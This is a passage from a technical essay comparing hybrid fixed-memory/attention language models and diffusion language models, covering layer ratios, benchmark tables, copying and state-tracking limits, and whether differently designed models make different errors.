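The vector h is the state, b determines where the new input goes, and c determines what the layer reads out. Earlier state-space layers used the same coefficients for every token, so they could not adjust what they kept based on the text. Mamba computes b, c and the step size Δ from the current token. The decay is αₜ = exp(−aΔₜ), where a is a learned positive number. If a is 1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and gives the new token much more weight.

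In the original Mamba, different entries of the state decay at different rates. Mamba-2 uses one rate per head, which suits GPUs better and makes the layer a form of linear attention with decay. The comparison of update rules in *Kimi Linear* writes it as

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here b serves as the key, x as the value and c as the query. Mamba-2 has no delta rule, so it can fade the old count of red bicycles but can't replace it without fading everything else stored in the same head.

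### Why some attention layers remain

Whatever the update rule, a matrix of fixed size can't hold every name and number in a long document, but an attention layer can look up the exact token. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Moonshot's KDA, therefore combines the two kinds of layer. Raschka explains the attention layers in Alibaba's hybrids the same way, saying that DeltaNet retrieves content less precisely than attention does.

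*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the ratio of fixed-memory layers to attention layers, using several kinds of fixed-memory layer. Average scores on language tests stayed mostly between 0.55 and 0.57. Scores on RULER, the set of retrieval tasks discussed earlier, ranged from 0.1 to 0.35 without any attention layers, compared with about 0.42 for full attention. With one attention layer for every three fixed-memory layers, most of the hybrids came close to 0.42 or exceeded it.

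Hybr
ids also depend heavily on their fixed-memory linear layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the linear layers multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because a 3:1 hybrid has three times as many linear layers to remove, and a trained model depends on whatever layers it was trained with. Still, the result is consistent with the linear layers doing most of the ordinary language processing and the attention layers retrieving details.

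### How developers chose the ratio

Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in March 2024, was the first large-scale hybrid of this kind. It has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. In AI21's smaller test models, ratios of 3:1 and 7:1 performed about equally well, so the company chose 7:1, which needs less compute. The Zamba2 models save memory differently. They insert attention blocks with shared weights at intervals into a stack of Mamba-2 layers (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). The 7-billion-parameter version has 13 such blocks among 81 layer positions.

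Moonshot tested different ratios of KDA to MLA layers in 16-layer models trained with the same amount of computation. The validation text differed considerably from the training text. Lower perplexity is better.

| KDA layers per MLA layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all MLA) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

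Moonshot chose a 3:1 ratio. A 1:1 ratio was almost as good but would have doubled the number of layers with a growing cache. *What Broke & Why* attributes the worse result at 7:1 to a loss of long-range retrieval, but Moonshot trained models of this size on texts of only 4,096 tokens, so long-range retrieval could have made little difference. The differences between neighboring ratios are also small enough that training with another random seed might change their order.

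*What Broke & Why* also cites the fact that the developers of Kimi, Qwen and OLMo Hybrid all arrived at a 3:1 ratio without coordinating as evidence for that ratio. Their choices may not have been fully independent, because Alibaba had already published Qwen3-Next, which has a 3:1 ratio, when *Kimi Linear* appeared in October 2025.

Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* presents the design as a way to make long contexts and larger models cheaper to train and run. The Qwen team chose Gated DeltaNet over Mamba-2, which runs slightly faster but performed worse. The team also added a gate that scales the output of the attention layers, which Raschka considers essentially a stability measure.

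NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use fewer attention layers. They consist mostly of Mamba-2 and feed-forward layers, with 6 to 12 GQA layers depending on size. In 2024, NVIDIA researchers found that small hybrids had the lowest loss when attention made up about 8% of all layers, counting feed-forward layers separately. By the same count, attention makes up 9 to 12% of the layers in the three main Nemotron 3 models.

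Ant Group has changed both its fixed-memory layer and the ratio of those layers to attention layers. Ling 2.5, a trillion-parameter model from February 2026, has seven layers of Lightning Attention for each MLA layer. Lightning Attention is a simpler form of linear attention that doesn't use the delta rule. Raschka reports that Ling 2.5 generated text 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, an attention-only model of the same total size, on sequences of 32,000 tokens. In August, the company switched to KDA at a 5:1 ratio in Ling 3.0 Flash, then returned to 7:1 for a larger version in October.

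The table draws on Raschka's gallery. The last column shows how much the KV cache grows with each token and excludes the state of the fixed-memory layers.

| Model | Fixed-memory layers | Attention layers | Ratio | Cache growth per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 GQA | 5:1 | 8 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 GQA | 4:1 | 12 KiB |
| Qwen3.5, 397B (Alibaba) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 GQA | 3:1 | 30 KiB |
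| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 69 KDA | 24 MLA | 2.9:1 | 27 KiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 34 KDA | 11 sparse MLA | 3.1:1 | 11.7 KiB |
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | 70 Lightning Attention | 10 MLA | 7:1 | 11.2 KiB |
| Ling 3.0 Flash (Ant Group) | 35 KDA | 7 MLA | 5:1 | 7.9 KiB |

Raschka finds the layer ratio more informative than the label "hybrid attention". The attention type also matters. Qwen3.5 has far fewer attention layers than Kimi K3, but its cache grows slightly faster.

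### Hybrids and full attention on the same data

*Kimi Linear* also contains one of the larger same-data comparisons. Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One used MLA in every layer. The other two were 3:1 hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other, Kimi Linear itself, with KDA. The last three tests in the table use texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

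| Test | All MLA | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| CRUXEval (finding a program's input) | 51.6 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| CRUXEval (finding a program's output) | 61.5 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| RULER (retrieval) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
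| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining facts from documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that Kimi Linear beat full MLA on every task by a sizable margin. Their tables contain exceptions, including LongBench v2 and Frames, but Kimi Linear won most of the comparisons. A hybrid can therefore match an attention-only model of the same size, at least on tests like these.

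If fixed-memory layers caused a characteristic set of mistakes, the two hybrids should both score higher or both score lower than the MLA model on a given test. They did so on exam questions, LongBench v2, Frames and the two programming tests other than the one on finding a program's output. On the other four tests, one hybrid scored higher than the MLA model and the other scored lower. The choice between Gated DeltaNet and KDA often affected scores as much as the choice between a hybrid and full attention, although chance may explain some of the smaller gaps.

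Further training also erased one of the differences. Before instruction tuning, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid led the MLA model by 3.6 points on EvalPlus. After both had the same tuning, they scored 62.5 and 62.6. Either post-training made up for what the MLA model lacked, or the original gap was partly noise.

Kimi Linear has no position markers in its attention layers. Its KDA layers already provide information about order, because an older entry has been through more decay steps than a recent one. When Moonshot put RoPE back into the attention layers, the average score on long-context tests fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below the MLA model's 52.2, while scores on short tests stayed similar. The KDA layers alone therefore did not produce Kimi Linear's overall advantage on long texts, which also depended on leaving position markers out of the attention layers.

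Developers can also turn a finished attention-only model into a hybrid. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) did this with two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, by replacing three-quarters of their attention layers and training each hybrid to imitate its original. The method worked with both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3, a newer Mamba layer, and the hybrids kept most of the originals' reasoning ability. Because a hybrid made this way inherits most of its weights from the original and is trained to imitate it, it would probably make many of the same mistakes. Knowing that a model is a hybrid is therefore not enough to predict whether its errors will be independent.

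### Kimi K3 and the cost of a fixed state

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, is the largest model to use the design. Raschka describes it in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Its 93 layers repeat the pattern of three KDA layers and one MLA layer, with an extra MLA layer at the end.

Each KDA layer has 96 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix. Assuming two-byte numbers, codepointer puts the fixed state at about 222 MiB per conversation, including some small convolution caches. The state takes up this memory from the first token, whereas a KV cache starts empty, so K3 needs more memory than an all-MLA version would for conversations shorter than about 2,900 tokens. At a million tokens, it needs about 27 GiB instead of 105. SGLang lists a fixed state of about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs. The total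 of about 430 MB is nearly twice codepointer's figure, and is what the matrices would take up if the software stored them as four-byte numbers.

The fixed-size state also complicates prefix caching. Conversations can share a KV cache because new tokens only add entries, but in a KDA layer each new token changes the whole state. SGLang handles this by saving read-only copies of the state at certain points in the text and giving each conversation its own copy to modify.

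K3 shows that a hybrid can perform near the frontier. Codepointer reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models on its overall index, scoring 57.1. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, and the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. How much KDA contributed is unclear. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's own announcement, reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but attributes the gain jointly to KDA, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better data and training.

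### Which labs use hybrids

Alibaba has gone furthest in making hybrids its standard design. Raschka saw Qwen3.5 as moving the hybrid from a side branch into the main Qwen series, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept combining Gated DeltaNet with gated attention through Qwen3.8. The newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model, an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, keeps the 3:1 ratio but makes the remaining attention layers sparse.

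Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash also combine fixed-memory layers with sparse attention, so neither has an attention layer that covers every earlier token in a long text. Once the KDA layers have lost a detail, it is available only if an indexer selects it, so the two kinds of layer could both miss a fact whose relevance becomes clear only later in the text.

Hybrids from different companies are also becoming more alike. Moonshot, Z.ai, Ant Group and the South Korean company Upstage have all released models with KDA. Someone who picked two hybrids from different labs, hoping for independent errors, might well get the same fixed-memory layer in both.

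Many leading open-weight developers still don't use fixed-memory layers. In Raschka's gallery, none of the 2026 models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Tencent, Meta, Google, Xiaomi or Baidu has them. Z.ai left them out of GLM-5.4. MiniMax built an early hybrid with Lightning Attention, then returned to full attention and later adopted sparse attention. DeepSeek V4-Pro's compressed cache grows more slowly than the caches of most hybrids in the table, so a lab that mainly wants to save memory no longer needs fixed-memory layers.

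## The view that fixed-memory layers fail on different problems

If a cache of separate tokens and a running summary have different limits, a model that relies mainly on one should miss some questions that a model relying on the other gets right. A fixed-memory model reviewing a transformer's answers could then catch some of the transformer's mistakes, even if it were no more accurate overall.

Albert Gu, who created Mamba with Tri Dao, makes this case in the 2025 Goomba Lab essay *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*. Gu compares transformers to databases, which store every item for later use, and state-space models (SSMs) to brains, which constantly update a limited memory. People remember the course of a long friendship without recalling every conversation, but few could recite a phone book after reading it once.

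Gu argues that attention also has a weakness. Because it stores one entry per token, it works best when each token means something, which is usually true of words but not of single characters. Gu's lab tested this by training models on text split into single bytes, roughly one per letter. Mamba predicted the text better than a transformer that was trained on the same data and used twice as much computation. With ordinary tokens, Gu expects the two to be about equal, or the transformer to be slightly ahead. The description of an April 2026 lecture by Gu, quoted in *Pre-Read* (2026), has the same theme.

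The essay also says that recent fixed-memory layers resemble one another far more than they resemble attention. If so, choosing Gated DeltaNet over Mamba-2 would add little variety. Moonshot's comparison fits this less well, since switching from one fixed-memory layer to another often changed scores as much as switching from a hybrid to full attention.

### The memory bound on copying

One limit of a fixed memory follows from simple counting. Suppose a model reads a string and must then repeat it using only its state. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it will produce the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are Dᴸ strings of length L, so the share of strings that the model copies incorrectly is at least

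1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model must fail on at least 94% of them, however well its developers train it. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for any model whose state has a fixed size. Real states are much larger than 10 bits. A thousand 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, because each token takes about 15.6 bits.

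The bound assumes random strings. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a model can compress it and copy more than the formula suggests.

Attention avoids the bound because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that even a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by lookup. It searches the original for the last few tokens it wrote, then writes the token that follows them. This fails when the same sequence occurs twice. If a text mentions "the red door" and later "the red gate", a model that matches only two words has no basis for choosing between "door" and "gate". In theory, a fixed-memory model fails on long strings with little pattern, while this kind of transformer fails on strings that repeat themselves.

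### Copying and lookup in practice

Jelassi and colleagues trained small models, most with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters with about a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-memory model needed. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 letters had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one transformer with a specially designed method of marking position copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

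To find out how that transformer copied, the researchers inserted repeated sequences into the strings. Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but repeats of five or more reduced it. The model had apparently learned to match on about five letters, and it failed where the theory predicted.

A lookup test showed that the order of the text matters too. The models received a string and a short sequence from it, and had to write what followed that sequence. When the short sequence came after the string, the fixed-memory models did badly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they matched the best transformer and beat the others, because they could ignore the irrelevant parts of the string.

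Pretrained models showed the same weakness in recall. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Mamba predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. But when the models had to find a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, made copying harder for both families, but more so for Mamba. Even the largest Mamba never copied a shuffled 300-token passage correctly.

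### Tracking swapped objects

Some problems require little storage but many updates in the right order. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and a text says to swap the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5. The ball ends up in position 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 3, so counting the swaps of each kind is not enough to find it. By contrast, to tell whether a lamp that started off is now on, a reader only needs to know whether its switch was pressed an odd or even number of times.

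A model with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of successive steps to write each token, however long the text is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth with gates that turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Earlier work had shown that transformers are limited to this class. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves the same limit for Mamba and for S4, an earlier state-space layer.

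Tracking five swapped objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that every other problem in the class can be turned into it. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) notes that this was still unproved. If it is larger, no transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track the objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

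Mamba's update rule makes such problems hard, even though reading text in order and carrying a state forward would seem to suit them. The rule shrinks each entry of the state separately and then adds new information, but a swap has to move something from one entry to another.

Merrill and colleagues trained several designs on long sequences of rearrangements and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90% accuracy. An older-style recurrent network needed one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two, often more. Under this theory, plain Mamba should therefore fail on the same hard problems as a transformer, though perhaps at somewhat greater lengths.

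Merrill and colleagues also proved that a layer can escape the limit if each token can choose a full matrix by which to multiply the state. The delta rule uses a restricted version of such a matrix. When the new value is zero, the delta-rule update becomes

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Let the state (1, 0) mean that the ball is in the first of two positions, and let the key be (0.707, −0.707). Reading the state with this key gives 0.707. If β is 2, the layer subtracts 2 × 0.707 × (0.707, −0.707) = (1, −1). The result is (0, 1), so the ball has moved to the second position. With five positions, each swap needs its own key but still takes only one update.

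If β is 1, the same step gives (0.5, 0.5), and the layer no longer records where the ball is. Delta-rule layers usually keep β between zero and one, so a hybrid that contains them doesn't automatically have this ability. Decay can also blur the result.

*A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) reviews several results, including a proof that a single layer of a type related to Mamba can't track any system of reversible steps in which order matters. Stacking layers helps with some of these systems, but not with tracking five objects as they are swapped. Another study it reviews found that transformers need far more training data as the number of possible states and the length of the text increase, and that learning to track states at one length hardly helps them at another.

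Transformers and state-space models also differ on easier problems. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, by Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, reports that they cover different parts of the complexity class TC⁰. Jelassi and colleagues cite a task in which a model has to remember a small piece of information that keeps changing. Transformers failed at it when the test texts differed from their training texts, while an older recurrent network had no difficulty.

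### Three designs trained on the same text

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), from a group led by NVIDIA, is the most useful early comparison at a realistic size. It compares a transformer, two models without attention (Mamba and Mamba-2), and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. All the models used the same data, tokenizer and main training settings. One set was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and another, which left out the original Mamba, on 3.5 trillion.

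After the shorter training, the transformer scored 46.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the prompt included five worked examples. Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not much better than guessing among four options. In this usual format, the prompt lists four answers labeled A to D, and the model has to give a letter. When Waleffe and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, without listing the options, the transformer scored 39.2% and Mamba-2 scored 38.2%. Mamba-2 had apparently learned about as much as the transformer but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap in the usual format was only 1.4 points.

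The gap on the phone-book task lasted longer. The transformer found numbers almost perfectly in phone books up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Both attention-free models began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still failed beyond about 1,000 after the longer training. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, a pattern the researchers call fuzzy memory. Giving the name before the phone book helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

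The counting bound can't explain these failures. Mamba-2's state has about 59 million numbers, based on the dimensions that Waleffe and colleagues report. At two bytes each, that is enough room for more than 50 million tokens from its vocabulary, far more than the phone book required. The model hadn't learned to store the phone book exactly, so more or different training might reduce the gap, although tripling the amount of training text did not close it.

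The table shows some results after 3.5 trillion tokens. The last three tests come from RULER and use texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five worked examples) | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 69.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| Finding a planted fact among decoys | 94.0 | 13.8 | 95.5 |
| Tracking variables | 79.2 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
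| Extracting keywords | 76.3 | 76.6 | 65.6 |

Four attention layers were enough to give the hybrid the retrieval ability that Mamba-2 lacked. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 of the study's standard short tests, by 2.65 points on average, and made no errors on phone books of up to 5,500 tokens. A version trained further on long texts handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. But the hybrid scored about 11 points lower on keywords than either the transformer or Mamba-2, so it was not simply a mixture of the two.

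A large difference in scores doesn't show that two models would make good reviewers for each other, because a useful reviewer must get some questions right that the other model gets wrong. On the test with decoys, Mamba-2 might have missed every question that the transformer missed, along with many others. It could then never correct the transformer's errors, yet their error consistency would be only 0.02, about what unrelated errors would give.

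The descriptions of wrong answers are better evidence for the view. When Waleffe and colleagues tested variable tracking on texts of 16,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 83.2% and the transformer 7.3%. The transformer often copied the answer from the worked example in the prompt instead of solving the new problem. Mamba-2's typical mistake was to give a phone number that was almost right. Both mistakes fit how the models store text, since attention makes copying easy and compression loses exact details. But each result still comes from a single training run.

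The hybrid still seemed weaker at combining facts from different documents. On HotpotQA, which requires this, it scored 42.2%, compared with 48.6% for the transformer, when both could read 16,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the Mamba-2 layers because the question comes only at the end. But in RULER's version of HotpotQA, which uses different documents as padding, the hybrid scored almost 7 points higher than the transformer. Small changes to the prompt also affected the hybrid more. On another multi-document test, its score ranged from 10.6 to 16.2%, compared with 15.3 to 17.7% for the transformer. Some of the hybrid's distinctive errors may therefore come from the wording of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the question.

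### MiniMax's changes of design

MiniMax has used all three main approaches in large models. MiniMax-Text-01 (early 2025) combined Lightning Attention with some full-attention layers, M2 (October 2025) used full attention in every layer, and M3 (June 2026) switched to sparse attention.

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the first change. The early hybrids looked as good as full attention on standard tests of knowledge, math and long texts. At a larger scale, they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts or steps. MiniMax devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but could not be sure the tests would predict performance in still larger models.

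Practical problems also counted against linear attention. It was more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. The software for reusing stored prompts and drafting several tokens at once was also less mature. Sun thought these problems looked solvable.

MiniMax's account supports the view that hybrids fail on different problems, but it is hard to assess. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the model's technical report, repeats the claim about multi-hop reasoning without giving scores for the linear-attention models. The weakness may also be specific to Lightning Attention. Each Lightning Attention head fades old material at a fixed rate regardless of the text, as *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains. Gated DeltaNet and KDA adjust how much they forget based on the text. Differences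 among fixed-memory layers can be large. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) changed only the attention mechanism in a small Llama-style model, and Mamba-2 came much closer to ordinary attention than plain linear attention did.

The M2 report does give scores for hybrids with sliding windows, which MiniMax also tested and rejected. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the windowed model scored 72 on finding common words, compared with 90 for full attention. At 32,000 tokens, both scored 99. In simulated customer service, the windowed model scored 5 points higher than full attention on retail tasks and 11.5 points lower on telecom tasks. But Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that windowed hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head could learn to assign little or no attention to any token. MiniMax had added windows to a partly trained model, and Sun suspects that the model's long-range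 attention patterns were already too fixed to change.

Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on linear and sparse attention and expected both to become more useful as texts grew longer. Many readers still took Sun's statement to mean that more efficient attention had failed, and a developer of hybrid models objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had not said this. Eight months after Sun's statement, MiniMax introduced M3 to handle the long texts that agents need without the rapidly growing computation of full attention. Lai and colleagues explain that MiniMax kept softmax so that it could reuse existing software and hardware. Because MiniMax had good engineering reasons to choose sparse attention regardless of errors, M3 does not prove that linear attention makes worse errors.

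### Hybrids, tools and written reasoning

Defenders of fixed-memory layers can reply that large models combine them with attention layers, which restore most of the lost recall. One result suggests that a hybrid's fixed-memory layers may not need to remember distant text. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) limited the linear-attention layers to a window of about 4,096 tokens, leaving more distant text to attention layers without position markers. The hybrids then did much better on texts longer than those in training. When such a model misses a distant fact, its attention layers are probably more responsible than its fixed memory.

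Written reasoning should make it much easier to track swapped objects. The limit that Merrill and colleagues proved applies to the computation a model does before producing a single token. A model that writes down the new arrangement after each swap only has to carry out one swap at a time, and can read the previous arrangement from its own output. This helps both transformers and fixed-memory models, so it should make their errors on such problems rarer without making either design a better check on the other.

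Writing helps recall only if the model records a detail before losing it. Gu suggests letting the model reread the text, much as people look things up again. On the second pass it already has the question, as in the lookup test where Jelassi and colleagues gave the short sequence first. This may not be enough, as the phone-book results with the name given first show. A search tool should work better because it returns only the matching entry, but the model has to identify when it needs one. A model with fuzzy memory may instead answer with a number that looks right.

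Neither attention layers nor tools have clearly solved the problem of combining facts from distant passages. MiniMax reported this weakness in its linear-attention hybrids, and Waleffe and colleagues found it on one version of HotpotQA. But Z.ai's tests of sparse attention showed a similar small loss, and MiniMax's windowed models also did worse on multi-hop reasoning. The weakness may come from any method that keeps or reads less of the text. If so, a hybrid would be a poor check on a sparse-attention model's work on long documents, since both might miss the same connections.

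## The view that only a different way of generating text is a real departure

Models with full attention, sparse attention, fixed-memory layers or looped layers all generate text the same way. The model scores every possible next token, a sampler picks one, and the program adds it permanently to the text. On this view, models that share this process are variations on one design, and a reviewer with different errors would have to generate text differently. Diffusion language models do this by filling in or changing many positions in each pass, in no fixed order.

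Google's *diffusiongemma the developer guide* states the main complaint about autoregressive models, that they are "stuck" with a token once they have generated it. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model made from Gemma 4, put −25 at the start because it could change the answer while filling in the steps. The task was unusually hard for Gemma 4, though, because the prompt required the answer first and both models had their thinking mode switched off, so Gemma 4 could not reason before answering.

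A model that writes from left to right can in principle represent any distribution of text, because the probability of a text equals the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A perfect autoregressive model and a perfect diffusion model would therefore produce the same texts equally often. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Diffusion Models* that abilities such as following instructions come from fitting the distribution of text, whatever the order of generation. If they are right, the two kinds of model might share many mistakes when they learn from the same data. But real models fit that distribution imperfectly, and the order in which they learn to predict tokens could affect which mistakes they make.

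### Masked diffusion

Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was larger than any earlier diffusion language model. Its network is an ordinary transformer with the important change that each position can attend to the text after it as well as the text before it.

For each training text, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask with probability t. The model then predicts all the masked tokens at once. The loss counts only those positions:

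loss = −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | partly masked text), where i runs over the masked positions

Training averages this loss over many texts and many values of t. In a text of 100 tokens, about 10 positions count when t is 0.1 and about 90 when t is 0.9. Dividing by t scales both up to the equivalent of 100, so heavily masked texts don't dominate. With this weighting, the average loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model gives to the text. Autoregressive training minimizes that negative log-probability directly. Some later models leave out the factor 1/t because the loss then varies less from one example to the next.

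The model generates text by starting from a fully masked sequence at t = 1 and moving toward t = 0 in steps. In each step, from t to a smaller value s, it predicts every masked token. The sampler then masks a fraction s/t of these predictions again, usually the least confident ones, and keeps the rest.

Suppose a user asks when bats leave their cave, and the model fills the six positions of its answer in three passes. The table shows the most probable token at each masked position, with invented probabilities.

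| Pass | Predictions | Text after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bats 0.95, leave 0.60, the 0.90, cave 0.80, every 0.50, dusk 0.55 | Bats ▢ the ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 2 | leave 0.70, cave 0.96, every 0.50, dusk 0.75 | Bats ▢ the cave ▢ dusk |
| 3 | leave 0.98, at 0.99 | Bats leave the cave at dusk |

The first pass takes t from 1 to 2/3, so the sampler remasks four of the six predictions. The second takes t from 2/3 to 1/3 and remasks two of the remaining four. The model fixes "dusk" before "at", so the word that comes later in the sentence determines the earlier one. An autoregressive model would have needed six passes.

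If the sampler had kept everything after the first pass, the result would have been "Bats leave the cave every dusk". The model chooses the tokens within a pass independently of one another, so they may not fit together. For example, if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, filling both positions at once gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Diffusion can introduce this kind of mistake, which ordinary decoding avoids. More passes make it less common but take longer.

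### Revising text, and writing it in blocks

In the procedure above, a token stays in place once the sampler keeps it. The sampler could in principle mask any token again, but the model would first have to identify the wrong ones. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that standard masked diffusion models don't do this reliably. Their training loss covers only masked positions, so they never learn to distinguish correct visible tokens from incorrect ones.

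DiffusionGemma gets around this by using a different kind of noise. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, training replaces words with random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks, so any token might be noise and the model has to evaluate all of them. During generation, if a token's probability drops below a threshold as the surrounding text changes, the sampler swaps it for a new random token and the model predicts that position again. The claim that diffusion models can revise their text is therefore much more accurate for DiffusionGemma than for LLaDA's basic method.

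Most large diffusion models are also partly restricted in the order in which they generate text. In block diffusion, the model divides the text into blocks and fills in each one by diffusion before moving on to the next. Finished blocks don't change, so the software can use a KV cache, which LLaDA's original design did not allow. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists released models with blocks of 4, 16 and 32 tokens. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256. With 4-token blocks, a model writes a thousand-token answer as 250 blocks in sequence, so from one block to the next it works from left to right, much as an autoregressive model does.

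Training takes less computation with smaller blocks. An earlier study found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation as autoregressive ones to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters to check this. They also changed the scoring, because the usual method tests a diffusion model on random token orders that it never uses when generating text. The block models in the table have an encoder for finished text and a decoder for the current block.

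| Diffusion model | Training computation relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored in random order | 17.8× |
| Whole text at once, scored in the model's own order | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 16 | 6.3× |
| Blocks of 8 | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 | 3.0× |

A diffusion model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive, so the smaller the blocks, the more the model resembles an autoregressive one. Diffusion models with small blocks are also the cheapest to train, so a lab that cares about cost has little reason to keep the large blocks that might make errors more distinctive. Larger blocks do speed up generation, up to a point.

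### LLaDA and the reversed poems

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, it was about level with Meta's LLaMA 3 8B on the MMLU exam (65.9 versus 65.4), ahead on grade-school math (70.7 versus 53.1) and behind on the BBH reasoning tasks (49.8 versus 57.6). Qwen2.5 7B, another autoregressive model of that time, scored higher than both on all three. Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in training data caused LLaDA's uneven profile, so it may not be a sign of a different kind of model.

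Their same-data comparison supports that suspicion. They trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data and compared the two designs as computation increased. Overall scores on six tests were similar. LLaDA improved faster on MMLU and grade-school math. It did worse on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

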